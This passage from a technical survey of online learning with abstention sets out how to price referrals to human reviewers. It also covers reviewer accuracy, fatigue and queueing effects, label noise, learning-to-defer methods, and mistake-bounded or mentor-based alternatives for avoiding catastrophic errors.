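When abstaining means referring a case to a person, the abstention cost c depends on what a mistake costs, what a review costs and how often the person is wrong. Suppose a mistake costs M dollars, a review costs k dollars, and the person errs with probability h on the cases that the learner refers. Every referral incurs the review cost, and a share h of referrals also end in a mistake, so a referral costs k + hM on average. Dividing by M expresses this in units of one mistake:

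c = h + k/M.

*Learning to defer* is the usual name for research on systems that pass some cases to a person, and its cost functions often have the same form. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for example, uses α times the person's error plus a fixed amount β. (Papers in this field call the person an expert. Here an expert is still one of the N prediction rules.)

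The fast-rate theorem bounds average loss, so it applies directly with this c if the person errs with probability h whichever label is correct. In a single game, the person's mistakes add variance h(1 − h) per referral, which raises the constant in the high-probability bound but does not make the bound grow with T.

### An example in dollars

Suppose the person errs on 20% of referred cases, a review costs $5, and a mistake costs $50. Then c = 0.2 + 5/50 = 0.3. With 1,000 experts, Neu and Zhivotovskiy's bound is 8.6 mistakes, or about $430. The system's expected total cost, including reviews, exceeds the cost of the best expert's mistakes by at most that amount, however many cases it handles.

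If a mistake costs $500 instead, c falls to 0.21 and the bound falls to 6 mistakes. But each of these is ten times as expensive, so the bound in dollars rises to about $2,980. In general it is

M · (log N)/(2(1 − 2c)) = M² · (log N)/(2((1 − 2h)M − 2k)).

For h = 0.2, k = $5 and 1,000 experts, this gives:

| Cost of a mistake, M | Abstention cost, c | Bound in mistakes | Bound in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
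| $20 | 0.45 | 34.5 | 690 |
| $33.33 | 0.35 | 11.5 | 384 |
| $50 | 0.30 | 8.6 | 430 |
| $500 | 0.21 | 6.0 | 2,980 |

The bound in dollars is lowest at M = 4k/(1 − 2h), which is $33.33 here. As M falls below that, the review fee grows relative to the cost of a mistake, and c approaches one half. When M is far above it, the fee has little effect and the bound is nearly proportional to M.

### When a referral is worth its cost

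The fast rate requires c below one half, so the person's error rate must satisfy

h < ½ − k/M.

With a $5 review and a $50 mistake, the person has to be right more than 60% of the time for referring to cost less than a coin toss. With a $500 mistake, the threshold falls to 51%. With a $10 mistake, no person is accurate enough, because the review alone costs as much as a coin toss does on average. Whenever c is above one half, guessing costs less than referring.

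The formula also helps choose the reviewer. Suppose a generalist charges $5 and errs on 20% of referred cases, while a specialist charges $20 and errs on 5%. If a mistake costs $50, c is 0.3 with the generalist and 0.45 with the specialist. If a mistake costs $500, c is 0.21 and 0.09, respectively. The two are equally good when a mistake costs $100.

Here h is the reviewer's error rate on referred cases, not on all cases. The learner mainly refers cases on which its experts disagree, and these may also be hard for people. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time on a random sample may do much worse on the referred cases.

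The error rate need not be the same for every referred case. The AdaHedge learner described earlier, which never uses c, needs only a low enough average. Let A be its expected number of referrals and c̄ the average cost of a referral. Compared with tossing coins, referring saves A(½ − c̄) in total, and the regret proof uses no other fact about the costs. Therefore

R_T ≤ (log N)/(1 − 2c̄) + (4/3) log N + 2,

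even if some referrals cost more than one half. With 1,000 experts, c̄ = 0.3 and a $50 mistake, this is about $1,420.

Estimating h to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 250 referred cases with known correct labels when h is near 0.20. If h could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the operator should use the upper end, because overestimating c does much less harm than underestimating it. In the $50 example, this raises c to 0.35 and the bound from $430 to about $580.

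### How accurate people are on referred cases

*READY or Not* (2026) models the outcome of human review as part of the system. It argues against judging a system by its referral rate, because that rate doesn't measure what happens to the referred cases. Three experiments show how much the outcome of review can depend on how cases are selected and what people know about the selection.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind. In it, 198 participants judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs. Each participant saw 20 without any message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

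Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time on the wider collection of photographs. On the deferred ones, participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the one-line note. This sample of 80 was harder than usual, since the model was wrong on half of it, compared with about 42% of all deferred photographs. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake. The volunteers' overall accuracy would then suggest c = 0.14, but the accuracy on deferred photographs gives 0.52 with no message and 0.48 with the note. Guessing costs about 0.5, so referring costs less than guessing only with the note.

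Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made participants concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction, by contrast, reduced average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the note, they were right only 41.9% of the time. Difficult photographs also took about 5 to 10 seconds instead of one. The review cost k, like h, should therefore be estimated from referred cases.

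A larger study with professionals had a less favourable result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and preregistered their analysis plan. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They had no model predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that a simulated filter had marked as harmful. The filter withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones.

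On the decisions with marked predictions, clinicians were right 62% of the time without a model, 50% when they saw its predictions and 55% when it deferred. Withholding the predictions thus recovered part of the lost accuracy. The difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but clinicians failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often when the model deferred (42% of cases) than when they had no model (31%). The rate of unnecessary treatment hardly changed, at 41% and 40%.

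Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent. In an exploratory comparison, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, so experience may not explain the difference.

A single h hides this change, which is important if a missed treatment is more harmful than an unnecessary one. Let the two mistakes cost M₁ and M₀. The learner can then guess with a biased coin. If the coin chooses treatment with probability q, its expected cost is (1 − q)M₁ when the patient needs treatment and qM₀ when the patient does not. For a suitable q, the coin is at least as good as the person in both situations unless

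miss rate + false-alarm rate + k/M₁ + k/M₀ < 1.

This condition replaces c < ½. For the clinicians, the first two terms add up to 0.71 without a model and 0.83 when the model defers. If both mistakes cost the same, a review may cost up to 14.5% as much as a mistake when there is no deferral message, but only 8.5% as much when there is one. These limits are rough because the confidence intervals around the error rates are wide.

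The mix of referred cases can also affect accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested three learning-to-defer methods on chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the methods referred about a tenth of all images, they referred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. So if the training data are unbalanced enough, a person may receive mostly cases with the same correct answer.

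Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. They drew the images from those that one of the methods had deferred, after removing unclear ones. Participants received no feedback. One group saw equal numbers of both classes, while in the other two groups 90% of the images belonged to one class. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the others.

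People did worse on whichever class was common. They classified smooth images correctly 62% of the time when most images were smooth, 72% in the balanced group and 79% when smooth images were rare. This interaction was highly significant. The overall difference between groups was not significant in a model that also included the image's class. But c depends on accuracy over the actual mix of cases, and most of those belong to the common class. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after long runs of the same one. They suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

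With k/M = 0.1, the three experiments give these values of c:

| Experiment | Condition | Accuracy on referred cases | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | No message | 58.4% | 0.52 |
| | Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | 0.48 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | No model | 62% | 0.48 |
| | Told that the model deferred | 55% | 0.55 |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Equal classes | 75% | 0.35 |
| | 90% smooth | 65% | 0.45 |
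| | 90% not smooth | 66% | 0.44 |

The tasks and participants differ too much across the rows to give a general value of h. But several of these values are close to one half, where small changes in accuracy greatly affect the regret bound. Telling people about the deferral helped in one experiment and may have hurt in another, so an operator has to measure h with the same messages and mix of cases that reviewers will see.

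### Fatigue and queues

A person's error rate may also depend on how many cases the learner has already referred. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then falling along an S-shaped curve. In one of their examples, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. After the peak, a person who has reviewed n cases in a session of length L is right with probability

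0.5 + 0.45/(1 + e^(0.09(n − L/2))).

For L = 200 and k/M = 0.1, c starts at 0.3 and drops to 0.15 after five reviews. It then rises to 0.375 after 100 reviews and passes one half after about 114. From then on, guessing is better than referring until the person has rested.

Zhang and colleagues' method therefore accounts for both the current case and the number of earlier referrals, and it keeps the share of referred cases within a set range. On four image datasets, they report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same referral rate. They simulated the fatigue, however, so the results do not show how quickly real reviewers tire.

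Fatigue does not affect the benchmark, so the AdaHedge bound still holds as long as the average cost c̄ stays below one half. That average depends partly on the learner's own referrals, and the bound on abstentions gives the number of referrals to plan for.

Waiting time is another cost. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose uncertain answers go into a queue for review. Each query in the queue adds a small holding cost every round. The cost of a referral is therefore the review cost plus the holding cost of the extra waiting it causes, including delays to later queries.

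In their experiments, a mistake costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the reviewer completes a case in 35% of rounds. In the last round, when no further queries will arrive, a referral with b cases already waiting costs

0.25 + (0.03/0.35)·(b + 0.65).

The abstention cost c is 0.31 with an empty queue, 0.48 with two cases waiting and 0.56 with three, so even a short queue can push it above one half. Ignoring the queue would give 0.25 every time.

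Saketos and colleagues' learner has to estimate how often the model is right at each confidence level, and it gets the correct answer only for cases it sends for review. It uses a deliberately low estimate, so it refers more cases while it has little data and does not stop collecting correct answers too early.

Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers per question and counting how many agreed. This measure was nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time. After 100,000 queries, a method that trusted the agreement score had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. All these results assume that the reviewer never makes mistakes, so h is zero and c includes only review and waiting costs.

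### Labels and audits

The $430 bound assumes that the correct label arrives after every case at no cost. This is realistic for a loan, where the lender eventually sees whether the borrower repays, but not if a person has to produce each label. In that case, the operator must audit some of the cases the learner answers itself to keep a bound of order log N. Auditing 1% of a million cases at $5 each costs $50,000, more than 100 times the regret bound. At a fixed audit rate, the cost grows in proportion to T.

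Labels that arrive free of charge may still be wrong. Suppose each observed label is wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. An expert with true loss ℓ then has an average observed loss of e + (1 − 2e)ℓ. The learner can apply the same conversion to c and run the usual algorithm with the abstention cost

c̃ = e + (1 − 2e)c.

The theorem limits the observed regret to (log N)/(2(1 − 2c̃)). The true regret is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), and 1 − 2c̃ equals (1 − 2e)(1 − 2c), so

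R_T ≤ (log N)/(2(1 − 2e)²(1 − 2c)).

With e = 0.2, the bound in the $50 example rises from $430 to about $1,200. It still does not grow with T, but the derivation fails if labels are wrong more often for some kinds of case than for others. People's judgements often have that problem, as the experiments on referred cases suggest.

Training a referral rule also requires people's answers. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), standard methods for several reviewers require an answer from every reviewer on every training case, so three reviewers and 10,000 cases require 30,000 answers. With the paper's own method, the number of answers grows only like √T, up to logarithmic factors, if some rule in the set is perfect.

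### The best expert and the best division of work

The fast-rate guarantee compares a system with a single expert that never refers a case, so a system can meet the guarantee and still perform much worse than the best division of work between machine and person.

Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 cases are easy and 2,000 are hard. The best expert errs on 5% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones, so it makes 1,400 mistakes, which cost $70,000 at $50 each. Answering the easy cases and referring the hard ones at c = 0.3 costs as much as 400 + 600 = 1,000 mistakes, or $50,000. The theorem guarantees a total of at most $70,430.

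The learner may do better than this, but only if its experts disagree on the hard cases. If they all make the same mistake, the learner never refers, however good the person is. Adding more experts of the same kind does not solve this problem.

A rule that refers the hard cases could be one of the experts, but then the slow rate applies again. With 1,000 rules, some of which refer cases, the slow-rate bound over 10,000 rounds is 186 mistakes, or about $9,300. If the division of work above is one of these rules, the total is at most about $59,300. The slow guarantee is better here than the fast one because its benchmark is better. With the same mix of cases, this holds for any game longer than about 1,700 rounds.

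Learning to defer aims at this stronger benchmark. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Earlier reject-option systems used the same abstention cost whoever received the case, while theirs adapts its referrals to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. In their tests it was more accurate than the older approach at every referral rate. Mozannar and Sontag showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) how to train the classifier and the referral rule together from samples of the person's decisions. Their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it with enough data and a flexible enough model leads to the best combination.

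CoDoC, a medical system from 2023, uses an existing model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model or a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* cites CoDoC and describes a similar system for liver scans that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early fibrosis, so the right referral rule depends on the disease stage as well as the model's uncertainty.

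These methods learn from a fixed dataset. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that even recent versions with workload limits are mostly trained in advance. Its own method learns during operation how good each person or model is at different tasks, while keeping each within a long-run capacity limit.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the available reviewers and their accuracy change over time. The learner gets feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right. An opponent may choose the cases, but the labels follow a fixed probability rule. Under further technical assumptions, regret against the best linear rule for answering and referring is of order T^(2/3), or √T if one option is usually clearly better than the others.

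The cost of a referral in that paper is again the person's error plus a review charge. To keep it below 1, Dang and colleagues divide it by its highest possible value but leave the cost of a machine's mistake at 1. With h = 0.2 and k/M = 0.1, this lowers c from 0.3 to 0.27, so their learner refers slightly too often for the operator.

Saketos and colleagues also compare against a benchmark that may refer cases, the best policy for someone who knows the model's accuracy at each confidence level. For K levels, their worst-case regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this order. The regret falls to order (K log T)/γ if the model's accuracy at every level is at least γ away from the point where referring and answering have the same expected loss. This gap is an assumption about the data, like the margin conditions for ordinary prediction.

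Even the best division of work between the machine and the person may waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the machine gets one feature of a case and the person gets another. Whichever one decides is right half the time, so dividing the cases differently doesn't help, but a predictor that uses both features does better. In an extreme case of this kind, the label is 1 exactly when two random yes-or-no signals differ, so the two signals together determine the label even though neither helps predict it alone.

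*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) takes a step in this direction by letting the system correct a person's answer instead of always accepting it. The system learns its corrections only from answers it has paid for, and its regret against the best policy of this type is of order √T · log T. If the average gain per case from correcting answers stays above some fixed positive amount, the total gain eventually exceeds this regret.

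### One fixed price or several

The main advantage of a fixed c is that an operator needs only three numbers to set it. The guarantee then holds for any sequence of labels, without a model of how people decide or which cases they find difficult. A referral rule that adapts to each reviewer requires many of that reviewer's answers and may become outdated when staff change. The result for the average cost c̄ also shows that a fixed value does not have to be right for every case.

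An acceptable average can include referrals that should never happen. Suppose the person errs on 5% of one kind of referred case and 55% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. With k/M = 0.1, the abstention cost c is 0.15 for the first kind and 0.65 for the second. The average is 0.4, so the fast rate still holds, but deciding cases of the second kind by coin toss instead of referring them would lower the average to 0.325. Over 1,000 cases, this would save the equivalent of 75 mistakes, or $3,750 at $50 each.

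An operator who can recognise the two kinds beforehand can give each its own c and keep the same algorithm, because the theorem for changing costs covers this case. The same approach works for different reviewers, times of day and queue lengths, as long as the operator can estimate each cost without using the correct label. Estimating one error rate takes 250 cases, so ten groups need 2,500, and a few broad groups are often a reasonable compromise. Grouping doesn't help if a mistake is so harmful that no finite M is high enough.

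## Bounding mistakes instead of pricing them

A learner can keep its average loss low and still make one disastrous mistake. With the simple abstention probability 2·min(p, 1 − p), a learner whose experts split 99 to 1 by weight answers with probability 0.98 whatever the abstention cost c, and the majority may be wrong. The corrected probability m(s)/c makes the learner abstain more often when c is very low, but the learner still nearly always answers once the minority's share of the weight is far below c.

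The regret bound in dollars grows without limit as M, the cost of a mistake, increases. Suppose a reviewer never errs and charges $5, so that c = 5/M. With 1,000 experts, the improved bound (log N)/log((1 − c)/c) is 0.57 mistakes, or $566,000, at M = $1 million, and 0.36 mistakes, or $361 million, at M = $1 billion.

Liaw and Plaut (2026) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that work on abstention with bounded rewards, including Neu and Zhivotovskiy's, does not address irreparable errors. Alternative approaches either count mistakes and abstentions separately or limit the harm one mistake can do. Each requires an assumption that the fast-rate theorem does not need.

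### Answering only when the rules agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes the strictest alternative, in which a single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. An opponent chooses the cases. The learner may abstain a limited number of times, and it sees the correct label only when it abstains. The framework also requires that one of the experts be right in every case.

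With a finite set of experts, the learner answers when all remaining experts agree. Otherwise it abstains and removes the experts that were wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too.

With three regulars, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, and each pair is an expert. If all three come, every expert predicts no fight, so the learner can answer. If Ann comes alone, the two experts that name her as instigator predict a fight and the other four do not, so the learner abstains. If a fight breaks out, the two remaining experts disagree only about the peacemaker, and the learner finds out who it is by abstaining once more when Ann and Ben come without Cal.

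Each abstention removes at least one expert, so a learner with N experts abstains at most N − 1 times. With ten regulars there are 90 experts, so it abstains at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group separately might abstain 1,024 times, once for each group.

Li and colleagues designed the framework for learners whose choices determine which data they see. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly crosses a network and observes the cost of each link it uses. Its first path costs 13, and a plausible formula fitted to its observations predicts a cost of 14 for another path that really costs 12. An agent that trusts the formula never tries the other path, but one that recognises which costs it cannot yet infer tries it and finds that it is cheaper.

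Avoiding every mistake can require a huge number of abstentions. If at most one machine in a large stock is faulty, a learner that predicts a pass until it is wrong makes at most one mistake. A learner that is allowed no mistakes has to abstain on each new machine until it finds the faulty one. Another example is a rule that gives the label 1 only if every condition in an unknown subset of n conditions holds. It can be learned with n + 1 mistakes, but learning it without mistakes may take on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions, or about a million for n = 40.

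If labels are random, the guarantee is that the learner can state the probability of a 1 to within some ε. Any yes-or-no prediction it makes may still be wrong. For a single biased coin, reaching this accuracy takes (1/(2ε²))·log(2/δ) abstentions, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. An accuracy of five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 abstentions.

If every label is visible, a small change lets the learner work without assuming that one expert is always right. Whenever all remaining experts agree and are wrong, the learner restores the full set of experts and starts again. Between restarts, the learner makes one mistake and every expert makes at least one. So if the best expert makes b mistakes in total, the learner makes at most b mistakes and abstains at most (N − 1)(b + 1) times. This holds for any sequence of labels, and the learner doesn't need to randomize.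 With 1,000 experts and b = 5, it makes at most 5 mistakes and abstains at most 5,994 times.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Even one permitted mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, again assume that one expert is always right, but their learner sees every label. If it may make j mistakes, it needs at most

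(j + 1)·N^(1/(j+1))

abstentions. For 10,000 experts the limits are:

| Mistakes permitted | Most abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 13 (always following the majority) | 0 |

If the learner is allowed one mistake, it abstains when at least 100 of the remaining experts are in the minority and otherwise follows the majority. Before its first mistake, each abstention removes at least 100 experts, so it abstains at most 100 times. If it follows the majority and is wrong, fewer than 100 experts remain. It then answers only when they all agree, so it abstains fewer than 100 more times.

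Lowering the threshold as experts drop out reduces the total to about √(2N), or 141. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle in which someone with two eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. The person can drop the first egg from floors that are far apart, but once it breaks, has to go up one floor at a time with the second. A building with 100 floors takes about 14 drops.

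We can use the abstention cost c to choose j, the number of mistakes to allow. At c = 0.01, the worst-case losses in the table's first four rows are about 100, 3.0, 2.6 and 3.4 mistakes, so allowing two mistakes is best. By these bounds, allowing none is best only if one mistake is worse than about 9,800 abstentions.

The general method must track every expert, which is impractical when there are many. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for rules that predict 1 if at least one condition from an unknown subset of n conditions holds. The algorithm abstains when the answer depends on a single undecided condition and predicts 1 when it depends on two or more, so each mistake rules out at least two conditions. It makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes q of them, it abstains at most n − 2q times. The usual algorithm without abstention may make n mistakes, so the new one has a lower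 worst-case loss whenever abstaining is penalized less than a mistake. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2014) later gave fast algorithms with a nearly optimal trade-off between mistakes and abstentions.

### When an opponent inserts cases

Because these limits on abstentions hold even if an opponent chooses every case, they are very large or infinite for many sets of rules. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the setting mentioned earlier, in which an opponent inserts cases into a random stream and a fixed rule determines every label. The opponent may insert any number of cases, and the learner isn't told which ones were inserted.

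The learner's error is its number of mistakes on all cases plus its number of abstentions on genuine ones, so abstaining on an inserted case adds nothing. This makes thresholds on a line learnable, although an opponent can cause a loss of at least c per round when every abstention counts toward the loss. The learner answers only if all thresholds that fit the earlier labels agree, so it never makes a mistake. It abstains on a genuine case only if that case is closer to the true threshold than all earlier genuine cases on its side. After n genuine cases, the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1). The expected number of abstentions on genuine cases over T rounds is therefore at most about 2 log T, or 28 in a million rounds.

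Waiting for the rules to agree fails for slightly richer sets of rules. If rules predict 1 on two separate intervals and cases from the second rarely appear, almost any new case might lie in it, so the learner would abstain nearly every time. The learner does better if it answers only when the nearest labelled cases on both sides have the same label. Each mistake then reveals an unknown interval or gap, so the learner makes at most two mistakes when there are two intervals.

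Goel and colleagues extend this idea to any set with finite VC dimension d, if the learner knows the distribution of genuine cases. Their algorithm measures how much remains uncertain by ρ_k, the probability that the remaining rules can label k random cases in every possible way. It starts with k = d and treats each new case as follows:

1. It computes what ρ_k would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1.
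2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρ_k, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake reduces ρ_k by at least 40%.
4. Once ρ_k falls to T^(−k), it lowers k by one. At k = 1 it answers only when all remaining rules agree.

The probability that a genuine case leaves both values high is at most 5ρ_(k+1)/ρ_k. The thresholds keep this bound at about 5/T, so each value of k adds about five abstentions on genuine cases over T rounds. The theorem gives at most d² log T mistakes and 6d such abstentions on average. (The sum in the proof gives d² + d − 2 instead of d², which makes little difference.) For single intervals, where d is 2, the bounds are about 55 mistakes and 12 abstentions in a million rounds. The same guarantee holds if the learner doesn't see the label after abstaining.

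Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. Without it, Goel and colleagues obtain a total error of order √(T log T) for sets of VC dimension 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, cover every finite d, provided that the opponent fixes its inserted cases in advance. For any α between 0 and ⅓, their algorithm makes on the order of

T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) abstentions on genuine cases,

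up to logarithmic factors. At α = ¼, both grow like T^(3/4).

The algorithm combines many simple learners, one for every small set of rounds and every way of labelling it. Each learner treats its set of rounds as genuine and uses the cases from those rounds to estimate ρ_k. At least one of these sets is genuine, and the algorithm does nearly as well as the learner that uses it, without having to identify that learner. The algorithm ignores each learner's first predictions, then follows a majority vote if enough learners still give an answer. It is far too slow to run in practice because it needs so many learners.

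Yu and Blanchard also prove that such a trade-off is unavoidable. For a certain set of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force every learner to make at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 abstentions on genuine cases. With α = ½ and a million rounds, that is 31 mistakes or 500 abstentions. Goel and colleagues' algorithm matches these exponents at VC dimension 1. Yu and Blanchard's general upper bound does not, but Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues match them in their work on inserted cases, described earlier.

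An opponent that can react to the learner can choose cases that distort the estimates. Against such an opponent, Yu and Blanchard's bounds require additional structure, which linear classifiers have. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether a similar result holds for every set of finite VC dimension.

All these results allow unlimited abstentions on inserted cases. An operator who pays for each review would have to pay for these too, so an opponent could raise the operator's costs or overload the reviewers by inserting cases.

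### Asking a mentor before an irreparable mistake

Even a few mistakes are too many if one of them can be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore measures each action by its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. With a 0.01% risk per round, that chance falls to 37% over 10,000 rounds.

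The learner can ask a mentor, who shows what he would do in the current case, but it never observes the probabilities of catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The learner aims for regret to approach zero while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

The assumption that replaces a limit on the cost of mistakes is local generalisation. If the mentor's action for an earlier case x′ is used in a new case x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action for x by at most

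L·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the cases and L is a constant. Advice about a similar case is therefore nearly as safe as advice about the case itself.

This is not enough without some restriction on the mentor's behaviour. Suppose cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with L = 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. The other action adds at most a 0.005% risk of disaster per round. A learner that asks about only 1,000 sections has to guess in the rest and is wrong in about half of them. Over a million rounds, its chance of survival is about 0.001%, while the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any learner that asks in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

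Their positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a rule from a known set. Either this set has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the environment cannot concentrate the cases too narrowly. The learner combines two methods:

- It runs exponential weights on a finite approximation of the set and asks the mentor at random times to update the weights.
- Before it acts on a rule's advice, it looks for a similar earlier case in which the mentor chose the same action. If there is none close enough, it asks.

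The first method limits how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do, and the second limits the risk each time. If a case is described by a single number, a million rounds allow about 100 such departures, each with an added risk of about 0.01%, or 1% in total. The learner asks in about a tenth of the rounds. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

For cases described by n numbers, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again up to such factors. With n = 10 and a million rounds, the same calculation gives an added risk of 52% and questions in 72% of rounds. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when a few numbers capture what makes two cases similar. The mentor also has to be careful, because a learner that matches a careless mentor is not safe.

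### Caution without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that cannot ask for help. In each round it either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts according to an existing policy. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner sees the result only if it acts.

Here, a limit on how fast rewards change replaces bounded loss. The rewards for acting in two cases differ by at most L times the distance between them, and acting is beneficial at one known point. The possible loss therefore grows only gradually with distance from that point. The cases must also be independent draws from one distribution.

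A learner that tries an action without checking how unfamiliar the case is can have infinite expected regret after a single round if very distant cases are common enough. But caution does not help if every case is distant, because the learner can neither act safely nor find out whether acting would help. Liaw and Plaut prove that a cautious learner's regret can then grow in proportion to T.

Their algorithm acts only within a distance of about log T from the familiar point. It divides this region into small cubes and keeps acting in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. In n dimensions, its expected regret is at most of order

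T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(log T)^(n+1) + T·Pr(distance ≥ log T),

for fixed L and noise level. The second term covers opportunities that the learner misses by abstaining on distant cases. Average regret per round approaches zero for any fixed distribution, but slowly. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the first term without its constant is already 1.9 million, while a learner that always abstains has a regret of at most one million.

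The algorithm also learns by making mistakes, each with a loss of up to about L log T. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every sense, because a long enough game can make up for any particular loss.

### When a price is the better choice

| Approach | Main assumption | What it bounds | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | A mistake has a known, finite cost | Regret against the best expert | Harm as the cost of a mistake grows |
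| Li and colleagues | One rule is always right | Mistakes (none) and abstentions | Abstentions for many infinite sets |
| Sayedi and colleagues | One of finitely many rules is always right | Mistakes and abstentions | Harm from each permitted mistake |
| Goel and colleagues, Yu and Blanchard | One rule is always right and genuine cases are random | Mistakes and abstentions on genuine cases | Abstentions on inserted cases |
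| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's advice carries over to similar cases | Risk added to the mentor's own | The mentor's own risk |
| Liaw and Plaut | Rewards change gradually and cases are random | Average regret in the long run | The largest single loss as T grows |

Assigning a loss to mistakes is usually better than bounding their number when mistakes are tolerable and even the best expert makes many of them. If that expert is wrong in 5% of 10,000 rounds, the regret bound for 1,000 experts at c = 0.3 is still 8.6 mistakes. The learner that restarts after a unanimous mistake makes no more mistakes than the best expert, but its bound on abstentions is about 500,000, so it might abstain in nearly every round.

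If one expert is always right and the reviewer never errs, the choice between bounding mistakes and pricing them depends on how much a mistake costs. A learner that abstains whenever the remaining experts disagree pays for at most N − 1 reviews, which is $4,995 for 1,000 experts at $5 per review. The improved bound for the priced learner is $157 when a mistake costs $50 and about $5,000 when a mistake costs $5,000. In general, pricing mistakes gives the smaller bound as long as a mistake costs less than about N reviews.

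An operator who can recognise the dangerous cases in advance can send them all to a person and price mistakes in the rest, where the fast-rate theorem still applies.
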